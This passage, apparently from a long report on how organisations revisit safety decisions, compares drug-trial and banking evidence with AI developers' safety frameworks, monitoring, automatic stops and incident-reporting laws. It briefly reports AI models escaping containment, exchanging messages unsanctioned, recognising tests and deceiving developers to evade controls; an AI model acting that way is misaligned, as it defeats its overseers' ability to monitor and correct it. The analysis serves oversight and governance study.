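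Staff could still have seen on January 11 that waiting was the better choice. Healthy people rarely develop serious neurological symptoms, and this man was taking an experimental drug that acts on the brain. The other volunteers did not need treatment, so a delay would not have harmed them. Suppose a day's delay cost €20,000 and would avert a loss of €20 million if the drug was responsible. By the earlier rule, p × L > C, waiting would be worthwhile if the chance that the drug was responsible exceeded one in 1,000. The decision in the fialuridine trial was harder because the patients were ill and the drug seemed to be helping them.

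The French committee recommended that developers justify their maximum dose in relation to the dose expected to work, and that the industry agree on more careful ways of raising doses. In 2017, the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance on first-in-human trials along similar lines. The agency also asks sponsors to write stopping rules into the protocol. In trials with healthy volunteers, a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused should halt dosing.

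Under such a rule, staff do not have to establish the cause before they stop. But someone must still judge whether the drug is a possible cause, and a doctor who is certain of another explanation may decide that the rule does not apply. The investigators who blamed surgery for the first fialuridine death might have made that decision.

### Unseen or explained away

| | Fialuridine | Rofecoxib | BIA 10-2474 |
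|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The drug does not seriously harm the liver | The drug does not harm the heart | Repeated 50 mg doses are safe |
| First clear contrary evidence | A former participant's death, January 1993 | More heart attacks than with naproxen, 2000 | A volunteer in hospital, January 10, 2016 |
| Who had it | NIH, Lilly and the FDA | Merck, then the FDA and the public | Biotrial |
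| Response | Blamed surgery | Credited naproxen with protecting the heart | Gave the next dose before stopping |
| Detection delay | About 3 months (none if the January death counts) | At most 18 months | Days |
| Revision delay | Under a day (about 3 months if the January death counts) | Over a year to the warning, nearly 4 years to withdrawal | About a day |
| Explanation supported | Mainly confidence in an earlier judgement, partly missing information | Mainly that continuing paid | None strongly |

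In all three cases, someone in the organisation had contrary evidence before the final decision to stop. These cases make explaining away such evidence look more common than it probably is, because an inquiry has little to examine when reviewers had no warning.

The fialuridine investigators attributed several illnesses and deaths to causes other than the drug, but there is little sign that they did so to protect themselves or make money. The NIH panel found no pressure from Lilly, and the investigators discussed the most puzzling death openly. Their error resembles ordinary confidence in an earlier judgement, which can also produce escalation. Missing information contributed to the error, because they did not know of one death and may not have known about the healthy volunteers.

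Merck's conduct gives more support to the third explanation, that continuing is profitable. The company was selling a heavily marketed drug. It could have tested its claim that naproxen was protective, and it had results that counted against that claim. Some of its scientists may have sincerely believed the claim, so the first explanation could also apply. Doctors and patients had a different problem, because they could not see the unpublished trials.

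The delay in Rennes was too short for us to infer much about motives. Biotrial knew that a volunteer was in hospital, so the second explanation fits only if the staff giving the next dose did not know or did not connect his illness with the drug.

Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 incidents, that Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones, resembles Merck's. Both companies accepted the unwelcome result but attributed it to something other than their product, and each explanation implied a prediction that the company could check. Anthropic checked its prediction and withdrew the explanation after about six weeks. Merck already had placebo-controlled trials that could test its explanation, yet it kept selling Vioxx for nearly four years after VIGOR appeared. Anthropic had much less to lose, though, because it only had to give up an explanation, while Merck would have had to give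 up a drug.

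## Which remedies make organisations reopen a decision

Merck decided for itself when the evidence against Vioxx was strong enough to act on, and it had a profitable drug to lose. An organisation can limit its own discretion with a review trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges it to reopen an assessment if the condition is met. A stopping rule is stricter because it also fixes what the organisation must do then, such as cancel a product if its market share falls below 25%. Either rule helps only if people follow it.

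### Experiments on stopping rules and new decision-makers

*Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people respond to evidence that a project is failing. The three that worked best at reducing persistence were making a bad outcome less threatening to people, setting a minimum target that would lead to a change of policy if missed, and leading people to expect that others would judge how they had decided instead of how things turned out.

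The one replication listed in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* did not find that judging people by how they decide makes them less likely to persist with a failing decision. This remedy would suit safety reviewers, who can reason well and still be unlucky. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) first followed the original materials as closely as they could, then tried again with more people and stronger pressure to justify the decision process. They found no effect either time. They did not retest minimum targets.

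Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. Giving the executives better information or asking them at launch to write their own stopping rule did not help much. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, slightly better than giving the executives a stopping rule they had not written. Neither remedy completely removed the bias towards keeping the product.

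People who write their own rule at launch are probably optimistic and may choose a lenient limit, or may feel free to waive it later. Calder's limit of ten solved exercises is this weaker kind of rule, because the safety team set it for itself. The result on information is evidence against the second explanation, that nobody notices, but only where people already have the bad news. The executives in the experiment had it, so the experiment can't show how much an organisation that has heard nothing would gain from better information.

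Other evidence on new decision-makers is mostly consistent with this. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a working organisation and found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and later ones. Staw and colleagues found that Californian banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers left. But FORRT records a mixed result for the 2022 retest.

Replacing a decision-maker may not help if the successor identifies with the predecessor. The Kellogg School of Management (2009) describes an experiment in which people gave a larger raise to an underperforming employee whom someone else had hired, but only if they had taken the perspective of the person who made the hire. In another experiment, people took over the bidding in an auction from an earlier bidder. Those who shared the earlier bidder's birthday made many more bids and lost more money than the others.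 Gunia, one of the researchers, recommends an outsider with no connection to earlier leaders, but concedes that outsiders may take longer to understand the problem.

Sometimes it may be better to keep the original decision-maker. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a real option, which commits the company to only one stage at a time. People who had made the first decision on those terms took later bad news more seriously and persisted less. At Calder, the head of engineering could approve the agent just for the period up to June's retest and write down which results would end the approval. She would then have a reason to look for those results, and she would already have planned for the possibility of withdrawing the agent.

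### Results that narrowly miss the limit

A stopping rule can also make people more likely to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) asked 128 business students to decide whether to continue a failing car part. Some had launched it themselves, and others took it over after two years. Half of the students read that the part's market share had to be at least 25%. All of them then learned that its share had fallen from 25.25% to 23.75%. Of the students given the limit, 72.6% continued the product, compared with 50.8% of the others.

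In a second experiment with 129 students, the limit was 10% and the share had fallen to 9.5%. The instructions said that the company should end the project if it missed the limit, but 60% of the students given the limit continued the project.

| Market share and limit | Decision-maker | Continued with the limit | Continued without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.75%, limit 25% | New | 68.8% | 35.5% |
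| 23.75%, limit 25% | Original | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 9.5%, limit 10% | New | 56% | 25% |
| 9.5%, limit 10% | Original | 65% | 60% |

Liang's explanation is that the limit becomes a goal, and that people try harder when a goal is close. A share of 23.75% looks poor against the company's original hopes but encouraging against a limit of 25%. The limit affected new decision-makers most clearly, removing most of their advantage over the people who had launched the product. Each group had only about 30 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the result for new decision-makers appeared in both experiments.

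Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that a predetermined stopping rule reduced persistence. Liang adapted their case but did not find this reduction, probably because Liang tested only narrow misses. Liang still recommends stopping rules, with training for the people who must apply them. If Calder's agent solves eleven exercises against a limit of ten, the safety team may likewise treat the result as nearly a pass.

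A good stopping rule is also hard to write for a system that will change in unforeseen ways. Doerflinger (2017) suggests in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* that people who expect unpredictable change may do better to plan to think carefully at the critical moment than to plan a particular action. This hypothesis is about individuals, but it gives organisations a reason to use review triggers, which require a fresh judgement without dictating its result.

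### Staff who avoided the risky rating

In both experiments, Liang told the students the market share. In most organisations, though, employees produce the number or rating that triggers a rule, and they may have reasons to keep it within the limit.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, studied a bank that intervened once staff had rated a borrower as risky, either by monitoring the person handling the loan more closely or by giving the decision to somebody else. Both measures reduced escalation. But some staff resisted downgrading borrowers because that would trigger the intervention, and they increased their commitment to those same borrowers. McNamara and colleagues call this intervention avoidance.

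A lender could do this without falsifying anything. Suppose her client's sales fall. If she lowers the rating now, a supervisor will examine her earlier decisions or a colleague will take over the client. She can instead wait for the next quarter's figures, accept the client's explanation that the fall is temporary, and lend a little more to help the business through. The loan keeps its good rating, so the bank sees no reason to intervene. Before the bank introduced the rule, an honest rating would have had milder consequences for her.

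An organisation could easily overlook this effect when it evaluates its rule. Suppose 100 loans go bad and each would normally lose $1 million, for a total of $100 million. The rule halves the loss on every loan that staff downgrade, but raises it by 40% on every loan that they hide, because they keep lending. If staff hide 40 of the loans, the total is

60 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.4 = $86 million.

A manager who examined only the downgraded loans would conclude that the rule had cut losses by half, when it had cut them by 14%. If staff hid more than about 56 of the 100 loans, the rule would make the total loss larger. (These figures are invented.)

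A review trigger is weakest when the people whose work it would disrupt also decide whether it has been met. Calder's reviewers were in that position when they discounted some of the agent's successes in the June retest. A harsher consequence would have given them more reason to look for leaked passwords that could justify discounting successes.

### Changing the assessor on a fixed date

Another bank avoided this problem by rotating loan officers on a schedule. Its policy recommended that an officer handle a company for at most three years, so the chance of reassignment rose sharply at the end of the third year. The date depended on when the officer had taken on the company, and a generous rating could not postpone it. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) compared the monthly ratings that officers at the bank's Argentine business gave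 to companies with other banks' ratings of the same companies. The officers' ratings ran from 1 (safest) to 5.

During the first two years of a relationship, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor might soon look at the same company, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

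The ratings also improved where the officer ended up staying, so the officers must have been responding to the prospect of a successor. Ratings from the bank's computer program, which used the companies' accounts and repayment history, showed no such pattern.

The officers' careers help explain their behaviour. An officer who downgraded a company during the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. But the damage to her career was two to four times as large if she said nothing and her successor exposed the problem. Successors who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no harm. Rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less to gain from a good reputation.

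This strongly supports the explanation that people continue when it benefits them, because the same officers judged the same companies more honestly once their incentives changed. It is also better evidence about safety assessments than most research on escalation, because Hertzberg and colleagues measured whether people revised an assessment, not only whether they kept spending. But it comes from one bank, and the rule did not stop the ratings from deteriorating in the first two years. An AI model may also be obsolete before a three-year rotation takes effect.

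A company could pay people to stop, but *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* argues that this undermines the reward for success. Suppose a manager earns a $100,000 bonus if her product succeeds and nothing if she cancels it. She then gains by continuing, however poor its chances are. If the company also pays $20,000 for cancelling, she should cancel when the chance of success falls below 20%. But success is now worth only $80,000 more to her than cancelling, so she has less reason to work for it. Raising her bonus to $120,000 restores the $100,000 difference, but she will then continue until the chance falls below about 17%. A company can avoid this conflict for safety reviewers by not rewarding them for releases.

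*Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* points out that external oversight and divided responsibility require substantial resources and have other adverse effects.

### Independent committees in clinical trials

Many large drug trials have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who neither run the trial nor work for its sponsor. Investigators and patients usually don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The committee knows, or can find out, and compares the two groups at agreed points during the trial. It then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. A written charter sets when the committee will meet and how strong the evidence should be before it recommends stopping.

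In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, such a committee found a harm that individual doctors could hardly have noticed. Doctors in the 1980s gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. In April 1989 the trial's committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By then 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. A doctor at one hospital would have seen only a few deaths among people who were already ill.

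Committees can also prevail over strong commercial interests. In December 2006, the committee for the torcetrapib trial reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among those taking the placebo (the final count was higher). Pfizer, which had promoted the drug to investors two days earlier, stopped developing it almost immediately.

But a committee can explain evidence away too. While the VIGOR trial was still running, its committee saw more heart problems in patients taking rofecoxib. It asked for a plan to analyse them and let the trial continue. A placebo group could have settled the cause, but the trial did not have one.

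Committees address all three explanations to some extent. Their members have no earlier approval of the drug to defend, and their meetings ensure that somebody looks at the combined data. Members also earn nothing from the drug's sales, though the sponsor often pays for their time. Nobody has randomly assigned trials to have a committee or not, so the evidence that committees work comes mainly from individual trials.

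### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

A committee that checks a drug trial's results often enough will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. Statisticians usually call a result significant at the 5% level if a drug with no effect would produce one at least that extreme at most 5% of the time. That limit applies to a single check. If the committee checks five times, at equal intervals and by the same standard, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95^5) expected from five independent checks because each check includes all the earlier data.

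Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, and the committee looks after every 40 deaths until there have been 200. If a patients have died in one group and b in the other, the committee can calculate

z = (a − b) / √(a + b).

For a single look, the result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. That takes a difference of about 12 deaths between the groups after 40 deaths, and about 28 after 200.

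In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are very strict at first and relax as data accumulate. At look k out of K, the committee stops only if z is beyond

c × √(K / k),

where c is chosen to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. For five looks c is 2.04, so the limit for z falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. In this trial, the formula requires the same difference of about 29 deaths at every look.

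| Look | Deaths so far | Difference needed without correction | Chance of a false alarm so far, without correction | Difference needed with O'Brien-Fleming limits | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 | 5% | 29 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | 8% | 29 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 120 | 21 | 11% | 29 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 160 | 25 | 13% | 29 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 200 | 28 | 14% | 29 | 4.1% |

The committee can therefore look four times before the end and still use almost the ordinary standard at the last look. The real trials set their own limits, but their results would also have been striking by the limits described here. The two groups in the heart rhythm trial differed by 34 deaths out of a total of 78, and those in the torcetrapib trial differed by 31 out of 133.

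The disadvantage is that a harmful drug can go on hurting people while evidence accumulates. If 27 patients have died in the drug group and 13 in the placebo group at the first look, the difference of 14 exceeds the ordinary limit but is less than half the O'Brien-Fleming limit. Committees therefore often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and treat the limits as guidance to weigh with everything else they know.

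A limit for reopening an assessment can be even looser, because a needless review does much less harm than abandoning a good drug, but the limit still has to allow for repeated testing. If Calder retests its agent every month and reviews the safety case whenever the agent solves five or more exercises, an unchanged agent has about a 91% chance of triggering at least one needless review in a year (1 − 0.82^12). With a limit of nine, the chance is about 4%, but Calder would miss most real changes.

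### Safety reports and approvals that expire

Regulators also make companies reassess a drug after it goes on sale. On the European Union's standard schedule, the company submits a safety report every six months for the first two years of sales, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Each report assesses the accumulated evidence on the drug's benefits and risks. Reviewing the evidence together should help with the mistake in the fialuridine trials, where investigators judged illnesses one at a time. But the company writes the report itself and can fill it with reassuring explanations. It must also report serious and unexpected reactions separately and much sooner, so it is hard to tell how often the periodic reports alone change anything.

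An approval that expires puts more pressure on the company, because the drug leaves the market unless somebody renews it. Expiry is a default action, meaning it happens automatically if a review misses its deadline. The time between renewals limits how quickly they can reveal a problem. If an assumption is equally likely to fail at any time, the next renewal comes on average six months after the failure when renewals are yearly, and two and a half years after it when they are every five years.

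Under EU rules adopted in 2004, an ordinary drug approval lasted five years and usually became permanent after one renewal. In 2023 the European Commission proposed making most approvals permanent from the start. Drugs approved on incomplete evidence receive a conditional approval, which lasts one year at a time and requires the company to complete further studies.

The US FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval on early evidence and require a follow-up study, but the approval does not expire if the study is late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that companies had not completed the required studies for 104 of 278 such approvals, and that 35 of the 104 were past their planned completion dates. Midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure, received accelerated approval in 1996. When the FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2010 because the required studies had not confirmed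 its benefit, patients and doctors objected, and the drug stayed on sale. Threatening to withdraw a product has little effect if people depend on it and everyone expects the regulator to give way. A law passed in late 2022 let the FDA require companies to start the follow-up study before approval and made withdrawal quicker.

Even a completed study may not lead to a prompt reversal. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its follow-up trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

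Europe's expiring approvals have a mixed record. Blenrep, a cancer drug, failed its follow-up trial in November 2022, and the European Commission declined to renew its approval in February 2024, about 15 months later. In the United States, where the approval had no expiry date, the company agreed within weeks to withdraw the drug. Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, received conditional approval in Europe in 2014 and kept it through repeated renewals, although later trials failed to confirm that it worked. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewal in September 2023, and the approval ended in March 2025. Companies' willingness to cooperate seems to have mattered at least as much as the expiry date, and an expiry date has no practical effect if the authority always renews the approval.

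### Strength of the evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they make people revise or reverse a decision. The order in the middle of the table is debatable, because a controlled experiment with an imaginary product and a real trial without a comparison have different weaknesses.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
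| 1 | Changing the assessor on a fixed date | Officers' ratings became much more accurate as rotation approached | One bank; ratings deteriorated between changes | Continuing pays |
| 2 | A new decision-maker | Experiments with executives, and bank records | Successors may identify with their predecessors or be misled by a narrow miss | People defend what they approved |
| 3 | An independent committee with preset limits | The limits have known error rates, and committees have stopped harmful trials | No controlled comparison of trials with and without committees | All three |
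| 4 | A stopping rule set by somebody else | Experiments with executives | Can encourage people to continue after a narrow miss; staff may avoid setting it off | People defend what they approved |
| 5 | An approval that expires | A few drugs | Authorities can keep renewing it | Continuing pays, and partly nobody notices |
| 6 | Periodic reports | Mostly the reasoning behind them | The company interprets its own evidence | Nobody notices |
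| 7 | Rules that people set for themselves, or judging people by how they decide | Little effect on executives, and a failed replication | People can waive their own rules | People defend what they approved |

The first two remedies depend on a second person who looks at the same facts and has less to lose by reporting them. They help less where the second explanation applies, because a successor who inherits an incomplete file may miss the same change her predecessor did.

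Most of these remedies also require somebody to have named the danger beforehand. Calder assumed that engineers would run one copy of the agent at a time but never wrote this down, so no limit applies to the assumption and no successor would know to check it. Monitoring committees partly avoid this problem because they count deaths from every cause. The torcetrapib committee was able to recommend stopping the trial before anyone knew how the drug was killing people.

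## What AI developers and regulators now require

Some of these remedies already apply to AI. By late 2026, the largest developers had to review their safety assessments on fixed dates, after certain events, or both. Some of these duties come from law, and others come from the companies' own policies, which they can change.

### The developers' own frameworks

Most leading developers publish a framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it promises to apply once a model has those abilities. A threshold is the level of ability at which such a promise takes effect.

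Anthropic reviews its models mostly on a schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company reassesses them in Risk Reports. These come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If an assumption failed, the next report would therefore be one and a half to three months away, on average.

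The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, so someone who reads the report six months later will at least know what to check. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

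The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

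Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds that it sets in advance. According to the 2025 wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal councils had to approve a response plan when a model reached a threshold. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), the plan could include pausing deployment or development, and general release required a safety case approved by one of the company's governance bodies.

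In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified a level of ability at which the company would pause development, so almost none of the companies could be held to one. The scores measure the written frameworks, not the companies' conduct, and they predate Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's newest rules.

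### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows the Code. For each model, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable, along with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This comes close to listing a safety case's assumptions. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it reassesses the risks and updates its report on the model. The framework's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

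Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. A similar rule would have applied to Boeing when it strengthened MCAS, but Boeing considered whether the change required a revised assessment and decided that it didn't. A duty triggered by "reasonable grounds to believe" likewise leaves the developer to decide whether a revision is needed.

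OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first exemption would cover a case like Calder's undiscovered prompting method, where the model never changed. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that relied on the exemption alone could still leave a wrong figure in place. A company that releases models often enough could qualify for the second exemption at every check, even though customers may keep using older models.

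OpenAI's framework also allows, but does not require, lighter tests between full assessments when the company releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries matter because most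 of the known failures of 2026 involved models inside the companies or in tests.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count. A break-in that only exposes data may therefore not qualify.

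New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

In both states, the reporting deadline starts to run when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic took at least six months to find its fourth incident, so even a one-hour deadline would not have started until August. The deadlines speed up reporting to the state after discovery, but they may also give a company a reason not to look for incidents. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company covered by the heaviest duties.

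### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On September 28, 2026, while much of its frontier training was paused, OpenAI published guidelines that apply before a model is finished. It wants to make structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in detail.

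The team responsible for a run first writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model. For training, the team must look for exercises that reward cheating, and must track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For containment, it must keep attacking its own test environments to find weaknesses, and must store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

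A colleague then writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. This is a sensible response to the biased evaluation that Schultze and colleagues found, because it makes someone responsible for doubting reassuring results as well as alarming ones. It works only if the colleague feels free to write candidly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme, discuss this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that the dismissals and the way OpenAI handled them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute, but a dissenter's fear would matter whichever side is right about the dismissals.

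Next, senior leaders review the case, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of objecting to an unsafe run. Individual vetoes would stop the run 1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78% of the time, while a majority vote would stop it only 35% of the time. But individual vetoes also block more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs, individual vetoes block 27% of them and a majority vote about 3%. Real reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so their judgements are not independent and the benefit of individual vetoes is smaller.

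The guidelines also include a default action that, unlike a veto, doesn't require anyone to act. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. This would help when the right person is asleep or the alert goes to the wrong team. It would not have stopped the test on June 27, because OpenAI's on-call staff did respond to that alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is stricter, because acknowledging the alert isn't enough to keep the activity running.

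Under the provision most relevant to failed assumptions, the company is supposed to carry out a prepared plan for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw. Staff don't have to prove that the case has failed, and the run does not continue while they argue about it. If this rule had existed in May, the team that saw agents exchanging messages would have had grounds to invoke it, provided the team knew that the safety case depended on the agents being unable to communicate.

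Pausing the run does not undo the effects the model has already had. Developers use models to produce training data for other models and to grade their answers, so a misaligned model can influence later ones. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the guidelines therefore call for a way to trace such uses and remove their effects. With a similar record, Calder could see that a second team had relied on January's estimate when it asked for access to payment data.

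According to the same article, the leaders in charge of a run are responsible for its safety case and any incident response, and their performance reviews should reflect this. The effect depends on what the company penalizes. A leader who loses a bonus whenever an incident occurs may become slower to call something an incident, like the bank staff who avoided downgrading their borrowers. Penalizing leaders for missing or concealing incidents instead gives them a reason to declare incidents promptly.

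### What was in force by November

In September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep changing them. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Training ran without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and that the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

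An automatic stop of this kind addresses both delays for one assumption. It detects that isolation has failed and acts before anyone can explain the evidence away. Few other assumptions allow this, because few of their failures are so easy to detect. For example, no sensor can detect that testers did not try hard enough in an earlier evaluation.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. In August OpenAI required monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Applying such a rule depends on an earlier judgement of what the model can do. OpenAI got that judgement wrong before the Hugging Face breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was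 not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### Who decides that a review is due

| Rules | What sets off a review | Who decides | By when | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The calendar | Anthropic, with outside comment on some sections | Every three to six months | Models stay in use |
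| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 text, under revision) | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Company leaders, on an advisory group's recommendation | Before release, or during development if "Critical" | No release until OpenAI has reduced the risks |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A planned or continuing run, a new problem that could invalidate the case, or an unanswered urgent alert | Any senior reviewer can veto; the alert rule needs no decision | Before the run, immediately, or at the alert's deadline | Affected runs pause |
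| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 text) | A model reaches an alert threshold | Internal councils | Before general release | The response plan may include a pause |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to think the justification has failed, or a six-month check | The developer | Before release for deliberate changes, otherwise within a reasonable time | No automatic stop |
| California | The calendar, a new or substantially modified model, or a critical incident | The developer | Yearly, by release, or within 15 days (24 hours if life is at risk) | No automatic stop |
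| New York (from January 2027) | Much as in California | The developer | 72 hours for incidents | No automatic stop |

Scheduled review is the only trigger in the table that works when nobody has noticed anything, and Anthropic's August report shows that it can change conclusions. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the year's cybersecurity incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also downgraded a verdict from its February report. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months during contractors' conversations with its models, which included about 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters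 off* (2026).

The second case is weaker evidence for scheduled reviews than it appears, because the February report did not account for the gap. A review finds a failed assumption only if somebody checks the assumption instead of copying it from the last report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of these documents, called the August edition a moderately positive sign, provided Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

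Revision delay gets less attention in these rules, most of which specify when a company must write or publish something but not what happens to the model until it does. OpenAI's training guidelines are the main exception, but they apply only to training. Under every set of rules in the table, a released model with an overdue reassessment keeps running unless someone decides to withdraw it.

The remaining triggers depend on the developer's judgement, for example that a change is "material" or that a model has reached a threshold. The people making that judgement often approved the system or answer to those who did. OpenAI's board committee could in principle overrule them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee supposedly has an effective right to approve the company's actions and to halt a release.

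How much this discretion matters depends on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that must act unless it is 95% sure the model is below the threshold will act, but a company that must act only if a crossing is more likely than not will carry on, even if both have the same test results and are equally honest. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, and it did so with Astra in August. A rule of that kind makes ambiguous evidence a reason to review rather than a reason to carry on as before.

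### Thresholds rewritten as models approached them

A company can avoid the obligations attached to a threshold by moving the threshold in time. Eleven days after OpenAI announced that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which defines that term. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 29 months before February 2026 and then five between February 24 and July 8. According to Anthropic's policy page, the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The August Risk Report lists that change, a new threshold for the automation of AI research, and changes to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports.

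The developers give reasons for the changes other than escaping their promises. OpenAI says it needs rules that cover training as well as deployment and that suit more capable models. Most of the old text dated from December 2023, according to Constantin. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards when it announced the revision, which it would have had less reason to do if it were looking for an excuse. Anthropic has said since 2023 that its policy should be "iterative", and a threshold written before anyone had seen more capable models may well measure the wrong thing.

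Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, was a larger change. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and presented many of the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped to devise such policies in 2023, explains that the original aim was to force companies to build safeguards quickly by declaring it unsafe to train models with certain abilities without them.

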